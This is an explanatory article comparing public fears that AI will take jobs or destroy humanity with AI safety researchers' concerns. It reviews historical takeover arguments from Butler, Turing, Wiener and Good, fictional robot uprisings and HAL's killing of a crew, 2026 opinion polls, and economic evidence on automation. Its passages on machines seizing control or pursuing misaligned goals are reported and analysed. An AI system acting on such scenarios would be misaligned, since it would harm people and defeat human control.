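# Public fears that AI will take jobs or destroy humanity, compared with the concerns of AI safety researchers

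## Where the two fears come from, and who the researchers are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Two fears dominate popular talk about AI. One is that machines will take people's work, and the other is that they will turn on humanity and kill or rule people. Both fears are older than the computer. AI researchers share parts of each, but they often describe the dangers differently and disagree widely about how likely they are.

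### One play, both fears

Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* combined the two fears in one story. It also gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. In the play, an island factory assembles Robots from artificial flesh and sells them for $150 each. Its managers tell a visitor in Act One that a Robot does the work of two and a half men for three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, so any manufacturer who keeps paying human wages will soon go out of business. When Alquist, the company's builder, says that "all the workers throughout the world will be unemployed", the general manager, Domin, agrees. He adds that in ten years goods will be practically free and people will live only to perfect themselves.

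Act Two is set ten years later. Workmen in America have revolted and smashed Robots, people have armed the Robots against the workmen, and governments have turned Robots into soldiers. Human births have stopped. The universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, and armies and factories keep ordering more Robots. Then the Robots organise and issue a manifesto ordering all Robots to "kill all mankind", save the railways and the mines, and return to work. By the end of the play they have killed everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

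The fictional managers, under siege, argue about what caused the revolt in a way that later debates repeat. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, confesses that he secretly made some of the Robots more irritable and more human. Busman, the business manager, works out that Gall altered only about one Robot in a million. He blames the number of Robots, which nobody at the company chose, because "it's the demand that controls the output."

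### The fear for jobs

A century before Čapek, the Luddites protested against changes already under way in their trade. They were English textile workers who broke machines, first in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and the next year in Yorkshire and Lancashire, in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, they objected to employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and drive down wages. The government sent troops and made machine breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

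"Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes technology, which is unfair to the original Luddites. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, and the Luddites also wanted minimum wages, lower prices and an end to unapprenticed labour in their trade. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* describes the movement as, at one level, "collective bargaining by riot". The Luddites suffered displacement, which is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines, regardless of what happens to total employment.

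The British economist John Maynard Keynes considered employment as a whole in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay that came out early in the Depression and made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous. He defined it as unemployment that arises because people discover ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He noted that American factory output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacture might need only a quarter of the human effort they had taken.

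Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". In the long run he expected people to work less and everyone to share in the leisure. Within a hundred years, he thought, the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and people could divide up the remaining work, perhaps into fifteen-hour weeks. He dreaded the leisure itself, because he doubted that people whose ancestors had striven for countless generations would know what to do with it. He did not predict what people now fear under the name "technological unemployment", which is a lasting fall in total employment that leaves the losers to fend for themselves.

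The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum warning that "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines, was permanently breaking the link between work and income. (The other two revolutions were in weapons and in human rights.) The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and, with some reservations, the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The committee argued that because people rely on wages to buy things, a country whose machines need less and less labour can make enough for everyone while many of its people cannot afford it. It therefore asked for an adequate income for every family "as a matter of right", whether or not anyone in it had a job.

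They noted that productivity per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1961, while official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. They estimated that over eight million people wanted work, while the government counted four million. The White House replied courteously, mentioning that the President had asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy.

The forecast did badly. American unemployment fell below 4 per cent by 1966, and the share of adults with jobs rose over the next three decades. The committee could partly explain the low unemployment, because it had already said that military spending was propping up employment, and the Vietnam War then increased that spending. The long rise in employment is harder for it to explain. But the committee's point about wages and buying power does not depend on the date, and it comes up whenever people ask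 how anyone would live in an economy that needed little human labour.

### The fear of takeover

The fear of takeover began with a half-joking letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the English writer Samuel Butler published under the pen name Cellarius in June 1863. It appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machines. He argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, and that because machines improve far faster than living things, people are creating their own successors.

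In Butler's letter, nobody has to die for the machines to take over. People will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will live comfortably because the machines will still need someone to feed and repair them. Butler then calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and says that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. The letter is tongue-in-cheek speculation, which Butler later worked into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its last point is still perceptive, because a society can become unable to do without its machines even if nothing has ever attacked it.

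Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in earnest in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. Supposing for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, he expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. But machines do not die, he argued, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". This too is speculation, a few sentences at the end of a talk on whether machines can think, and Turing gave no mechanism beyond superior ability.

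Norbert Wiener explained how people could lose control of a machine. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) based his argument on machines that already existed. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, a program that learned checkers could beat the person who had written it. The author of such a program no longer follows how it reaches its moves, and it works faster than anyone can check. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only when it is too late to stop it, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

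A slightly wrong goal is then enough to cause disaster, even if the machine has no malice. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed only to maximize output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games and wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Readers can test the premises of his argument, and AI safety researchers still work on both problems it describes, that systems pursue the wrong goal and that people find out too late.

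I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, added the idea that progress in machine intelligence could accelerate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was hopeful at the time, and wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

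Good's paper contains a real argument, though he assumed without showing that each improvement would be large enough to keep the process going. In *Will AI kill us all*, Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who doubts the whole scenario, traces today's warnings of extinction to the novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge predicted machines more intelligent than people and called their arrival a "singularity". Klainerman acknowledges that Vinge took the reasoning from Good.

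Good also advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and films spread the fear to far more people than any paper had. In *2001*, HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), machines that rule the future send a robot into the past to kill the woman whose son will defeat them. Journalists bring up these films when they report on AI, though both are fiction and neither is a forecast. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP on a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking, opens with HAL and the Terminator before turning to Hawking.

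Hawking's warning was one of several in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far cleverer than people could seize control of the future in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Hawking, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and, in words that *Mocking AI Panic* quotes, "might also be the last". In December he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, which is the same argument Good had made.

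Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, and their warnings rested on other people's arguments. Some of the specialists Ingham and Mollard interviewed thought Hawking's warning was overblown.

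### Who the researchers are

An AI researcher is anyone who publishes or works on artificial intelligence, whatever they think of its risks. AI researchers date their field to a conference at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The field has a history of overconfidence. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher whom Ingham and Mollard quote, complained that predictions of AI within 15 to 25 years had been common ever since. Those missed dates are a good reason to distrust new ones, but not to conclude that AI will never arrive. Most AI researchers work on making systems more capable or more useful, and their opinions of the danger range from alarm to scorn.

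AI safety researchers work to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended or uncontrolled harm. Their oldest organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 to speed up AI development but dropped that aim within a few years. For about a decade, only a small group worked on the subject, and philosophers were prominent in it. In 2012 a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a centre at Cambridge to study "extinction-level" risks from technology, including AI. It became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* describes the proposal. Around 2016 safety became a technical speciality, with experiments on real systems, and the leading AI companies began to build safety teams.

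AI ethics researchers study whether AI systems treat people fairly, who should be held responsible when they don't, and how they affect privacy. Philosophers had discussed the ethics of computing for decades, but the present group of researchers formed in the mid-2010s, as banks, courts and employers came to rely on software that learns from data to make decisions about people. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Much AI ethics research, like this study, documents harm that is already happening to identifiable people.

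One person can belong to all of these groups. Russell, who signed the 2014 article with Hawking, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded a centre for safety research at Berkeley in 2016. He has also campaigned on an ethical issue, weapons that choose their own targets. A news story that sets "AI researchers" against "safety researchers" may well be describing colleagues in the same department.

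### The terms they use

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. The program in Wiener's bottle factory is misaligned because it pursues bottles when the owner wants profit. A badly aligned system can still be competent, and the more competent it is, the more damage it can do.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a system that can do most of the work that people do. Čapek's Robots, who type letters, grow corn and fight wars, would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not. Some people count only work that a person could do at a computer, while others include physical labour, so two experts can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the classic example.

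An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would pose such a risk, but a war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would not, however terrible. *Disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over society, with or without loss of life. Butler's well-kept domestic humans are an example. Permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, which surprises people who take "existential" to mean "deadly".

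*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure is a judgement that nobody can check against a record of past cases. Two people who give the same figure may still disagree, because one may be counting only extinction this century and the other any permanent disempowerment of humanity at any date.

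## What the public fears, and how strongly

Opinion polls about AI measure three different things, which news reports often conflate. Worry is how strongly people feel about a possible outcome. Likelihood is how probable they think it is. Priority is where they rank it against other risks, or against everything else they care about. Someone can worry that AI will end humanity, think it unlikely, and care more about food prices when they vote.

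### Worry, likelihood and priority

The highest figure for fear of extinction, a headline 73 per cent, measures worry. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September 2026, reports Americans' answers to the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The poll followed a month of public warnings about rogue AI agents. It also asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

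*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a review of polls for the research site Our World in Data, restates the result as 73 per cent who "believe there is a risk". That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show how large people think the risk is, and a hasty reader could mistake it for a forecast.

The Argument, an American magazine, asked about the likelihood of extinction in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did name AI. Most of the voters who named AI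 therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other concerns about AI.

The magazine's headline changes "likely" to "could" and "not in my top two" to "don't care". The second change is unfair to the voters, who could choose only two concerns. Jain thinks that people see the danger as theoretical until it affects their own lives, and that their opinions can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. That is only one case, and it may not apply to AI.

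Pollsters can also find people's priorities by making them choose between two risks. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose the humans and 33 per cent the agents. This is consistent with the 73 per cent, because the question about survival didn't specify whether an AI system would act by itself or on somebody's orders. Many Americans who fear for human survival may be thinking mainly of misuse, where a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system.

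The results differ again when people rate each goal separately. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, lists those two goals first in the center's own summary. They correspond to the two fears in Čapek's play, and respondents rated them about equally important. But respondents didn't have to choose between the goals, so the poll cannot show which they would put first.

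Some people have both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

### Who answers, and what they can answer

The AP-NORC poll used a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC recruits its panel by picking households at random, then contacting them by post, email, telephone and home visits (AP-NORC, *Survey Methodology*, 2026). Pollsters can use the known chances of selection to calculate how far luck alone is likely to throw off a result. For the 2,140 adults who answered between 24 and 28 September, that was 2.9 percentage points either way. Quinnipiac gets a probability sample by dialling random telephone numbers.

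Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and nobody knows how the people who join differ from those who don't. Roser left out polls that used these panels, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent.

The largest survey of American opinion on AI used an opt-in panel. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, published answers from 51,993 people aged 16 and over, whom the polling firm YouGov questioned online in November and December 2025. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, but that covers only random sampling error. A larger panel doesn't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. YouGov set quotas for age, sex, education and race, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match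 the census, but neither step can add people who never go online, whose opinions of AI may well be unusual. The survey is therefore better for comparing one fear with another than for measuring how many Americans hold either.

Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64 per cent. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points as worried, a generous threshold. Even so, the fear of a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

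YouGov polled 2,177 adult citizens, also from its opt-in panel, between 18 February and 1 March 2026. Forty-one per cent were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The question did not name AI.

The three results, 27, 41 and 73 per cent in order of date, don't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled in ten months, because the surveys asked about it in different ways. People working down a list of 20 harms can easily pass over one, while people on the telephone with an interviewer have to answer the question they are asked. "Will cause the end" is also a much stronger phrase than "could potentially threaten". Fear may have grown over those months, but only asking the same question each time could show it.

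The answers a poll offers also affect its results, especially whether there is a middle option. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a May survey with Bentley University in which people could say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Fifty-two per cent chose that answer, while 39 per cent said more harm and 9 per cent said more good. The Quinnipiac University Poll's March release of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a question about people's day-to-day lives that offered only harm or good. Of the 1,397 adults polled, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent expected more good.

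A journalist could cite a sound poll to report either that one in eleven Americans thinks AI does more good than harm or that one in three does. If the middle answer explains most of the difference, then many people who choose it lean towards "good" when they have to pick a side.

Offering a "not sure" option seems to matter less. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question, asked in February, that included "not sure". Sixteen per cent chose that option, yet 63 per cent said too quickly. The polls were seven months apart, so the close match may be partly luck.

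Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive about AI however pollsters ask. This is true of all five probability surveys in the review, which asked about AI in general, but not of surveys about some specific uses. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent that it would make life worse. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research and 16 per cent expected it to be bad.

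### What has changed since 2021

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the whole series, which ends with 3,488 adults in June 2026. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. In 2026, 52 per cent were, against 9 per cent who were more excited. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021 but treats the answers as one trend.)

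Nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the total went from 38 to 52 per cent as ChatGPT became widely known. It then hardly moved through 2026. In Gallup's shorter series, the share who saw more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

Expectations about jobs got worse. In Pew's surveys, the share who think AI will mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, recorded a rise from 73 to 79 per cent in one year. Quinnipiac recorded the largest rise, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. All three used probability samples but worded their questions differently, so a rise in all of them is better evidence than a rise in any one.

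The warnings of September 2026 affected public opinion less than the headlines suggest. When Quinnipiac repeated its question that month about whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, 53 per cent expected more harm, compared with 55 per cent in March. The share expecting more good stayed at 34 per cent. The larger change came earlier, as 44 per cent had expected more harm in April 2025. Someone can become afraid of extinction and still find AI useful in daily life, and Quinnipiac's March release has no figure on human survival, so nobody can tell from these polls whether this fear rose.

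Pollsters found wide support for caution in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development without stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on what AI companies should do, 30 per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed progress.

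These opinions are not very settled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned the same 1,241 people in early spring and again in summer 2026. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 per cent. But the correlation between each person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match, so a good many people had shifted in opposite directions and the shifts cancelled out. By contrast, opposition to new data centres (the buildings full of computers that AI runs on) in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

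### Jobs in general and one's own job

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but most workers are not worried about their own. This gap predates 2026. The headline of the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported it in April of that year.

Other pollsters have asked about people's own jobs in other ways. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete. In an earlier Gallup survey, which LatestLY (2026) reported, workers estimated the likelihood of losing their job to technology. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) gives the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults that covered the whole household. Arranged from the country down to the individual, the results for 2026 fall from 79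 to 18 per cent:

| Source and date of survey | What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | All adults | 79% |
| McClain and Park, June | AI will lead to fewer US jobs within 20 years | All adults | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | AI will reduce job opportunities | All adults | 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will be bad for employment and jobs over ten years | All adults | 58% |
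| Reuters, June | Worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | All adults | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | Workers | 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI | All adults | 29% |
| Saad, August | Worried that technology could make their own job obsolete | Workers | 27% |
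| LatestLY, February | Think it likely that technology will eliminate their own job within five years | Workers | 18% |

Arithmetic explains some of the gap. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. "Fewer job opportunities" also covers vacancies that employers never advertise, which hurt people looking for work more than people who already have it. That may be why the youngest adults were the most pessimistic in the March Quinnipiac poll, where 81 per cent of those born between 1997 and 2008 expected fewer opportunities.

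Wishful thinking may explain some of the rest. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics who worked on the poll, said people were more willing to predict a tougher job market than to "picture themselves on the losing end". She may be right, but a poll can't prove it because nobody yet knows which of these workers will lose their jobs.

The household figure is higher than the figures for individuals partly because it covers more jobs. A couple who both work have two jobs to lose, and a retired person or a student may live with someone who works. The 53 per cent for households is therefore compatible with the figure of about 30 per cent for workers.

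The Annenberg figure of 29 per cent is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 30 per cent, because it is a share of all adults, including the 30 per cent who answered that they were not working. Excluding them, about 41 per cent of workers were worried. The Annenberg researchers also asked about people losing their job or having their hours reduced, and reduced hours are much more common than an obsolete occupation.

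In two Gallup surveys, 27 per cent of workers worried about obsolescence, while 18 per cent thought it likely that their job would disappear within five years. The surveys were six months apart, but the difference is unsurprising, since people often worry about things they think will probably not happen.

Worry about one's own job is probably growing, since two pollsters have found a rise. Saad's 27 per cent was seven points higher than a year before. Gallup (2026) reached only 507 employed adults in that telephone survey, so chance could explain much of the rise. But the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete", also recorded an increase, from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026.

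### Age, party and education

Young Americans used to be the least worried about AI. In Pew surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Over the same period, the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56 to 47 per cent, while the national total held steady. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

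The pattern by age is less clear for jobs. McClain and Park found that about the same share of every age group under 65 expected fewer jobs, with older people a little less pessimistic. CBS News (2026), in a May survey with YouGov, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, the reverse of Quinnipiac's result. Quinnipiac's random telephone sample deserves more weight than YouGov's panel, though the age groups in any poll of this size are small. People in mid-career are the most worried about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 44 per cent of adults aged 30 to 49 feared losing their job or hours, against 29 per cent of those under 30.

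Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, and the two groups differ mainly in how strongly they worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The figures rise to 89 and 78 per cent when people who were somewhat concerned are included. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Milder wording narrows the gap, as in Pew's concerned-or-excited question, where the figures were 56 and 49 per cent.

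Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much they fear for jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans were worried about their household. In Anthropic's survey, at the end of 2025, the gap on job loss was only five points. The gap may have widened during 2026, but the surveys' methods differ too much to be sure.

College-educated workers used to be much less likely than others to have this fear, but the gap has narrowed. In 2023 Gallup found that the share of college-educated workers worried about obsolescence had risen from 8 to 20 per cent, while the share among other workers had stayed at 24. Two years later, Anthropic found that postgraduates were nearly ten points more likely to worry about job loss than people who had gone no further than high school. That reversal is doubtful, because the Reuters/Ipsos poll found little difference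 by education.

College graduates also expect more benefit from AI. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a probability survey for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, nearly half of workers with a degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with only one in five of those with a high school education or less. A graduate can reasonably expect these benefits and still fear job losses, since the same software that speeds up a lawyer's research may let the firm hire fewer lawyers.

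Anthropic also found that 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of people who never used it. The company suggests that using AI may reassure people by teaching them its limits, but it may also be that people who fear AI avoid it. The difference may not exist outside the panel. In the Annenberg probability sample, 57 per cent of heavy users and 58 per cent of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs.

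### Outside the United States

Americans are among the more worried people in the world about AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned, 42 per cent felt both equally and 16 per cent were more excited. The United States and Italy had the highest share of mainly concerned people, at 50 per cent each, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

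Some of that spread may come from translation, because the words for "concerned" and "excited" may not be equally strong in Korean and Italian. But a 34-point gap between two rich countries is too wide for translation alone to explain, and it is a good reason not to treat American polls as world opinion.

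## Does AI take jobs? The fear tested against the evidence

The belief that AI will take jobs combines four claims: that a machine can do a task people are now paid to do, that a particular worker will lose a job because of it, that an occupation will shrink, and that total employment will fall and never recover. Each claim can be true without the next, though people often infer the last from the first.

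AI can automate tasks without eliminating jobs, and it can eliminate some people's jobs without reducing total employment. A lawyer whose software drafts contracts may keep her job and spend the extra time with clients. A call-centre agent in Ohio may lose his job to a team in Manila that uses AI to translate, leaving the number of agents worldwide unchanged. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now, yet far more Americans have jobs today. An occupation can even shrink without anyone losing a job, if employers stop replacing people who leave. This hurts young people who would otherwise have been hired, and they are hard to count because they were never dismissed.

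### How automation can raise or lower employment

Many economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models how an economy divides tasks between people and machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it (the *displacement effect*). But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Both create work in the tasks that machines don't do (the *productivity effect*). In the model, automation always reduces the share of income that goes to workers, but it reduces the demand for labour only if the displacement effect is larger. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces is therefore bad for labour, because the savings are too small to create much work elsewhere.

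By contrast, when an economy creates new tasks that people do better than machines, demand for labour and workers' share of income both rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*, but their model does not guarantee that new tasks will appear soon enough to offset displacement. They estimate that American employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly than before.

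Within one business, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, a 1 per cent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1 per cent.

Suppose an office of 100 workers adopts AI and then needs 40 per cent less labour for each unit of output, and its price also falls by 40 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, sales rise to 0.6^(−*e*) times their old level. The office then needs 100 × 0.6 × 0.6^(−*e*) = 100 × 0.6^(1−*e*) workers.

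| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | 77 |
| 1 | +67% | 100 |
| 1.5 | +115% | 129 |

The AI is equally capable in every row, so nobody can work out what will happen to employment from the AI's abilities alone.

The assumption about prices is generous. If wages make up only half of the office's costs, the same saving in labour cuts the price by 20 per cent, and with an elasticity of 1 the office needs 75 workers. If the owners keep the whole saving as profit, the office needs 60 workers.

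Job losses in the office may also mean new jobs elsewhere. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 23 per cent less on the office's work. If they spend the savings on other things that people make for similar wages, that pays for about 23 jobs. But the 23 people who left the office may be unable to do those jobs, or may live far from them.

### The forecasts of 2013 and 2016

Two well-known forecasts reached very different results because one rated occupations and the other looked at what individual workers do. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations with a probability above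 70 per cent, which Frey and Osborne called high risk. News reports often presented this as a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear.

In a 2016 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but in a survey of workers' daily tasks, only about a quarter of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues estimated the risk from each worker's own tasks, kept the 70 per cent threshold for high risk, and found that just 9 per cent of American jobs met it.

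No simple test can refute either forecast, because both were about what machines could do, the first of the four claims. Frey and Osborne suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two", and L.E.K. Consulting's *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* describes their ratings as probabilities over 20 years, which would end in 2033. Readers who took the 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment have been wrong so far. American employment grew 13 per cent between 2014 and 2024, according to government figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025). The same government source expects employment to grow another 3.1 per cent by 2034, but expects some occupations, including customer service, to shrink.

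Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has done badly in at least one case. They gave software application developers about a 4 per cent chance of automation because the work seemed to need creativity, but writing software was one of the first skilled tasks that AI did well.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how far an occupation's tasks could be taken over by language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

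Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew about 6 per cent overall and 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap had been 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

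The 19 per cent figure is a comparison between two sets of young workers, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. In these firms, the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2 per cent.

Almost all of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, whereas departures would have risen if employers were replacing them.

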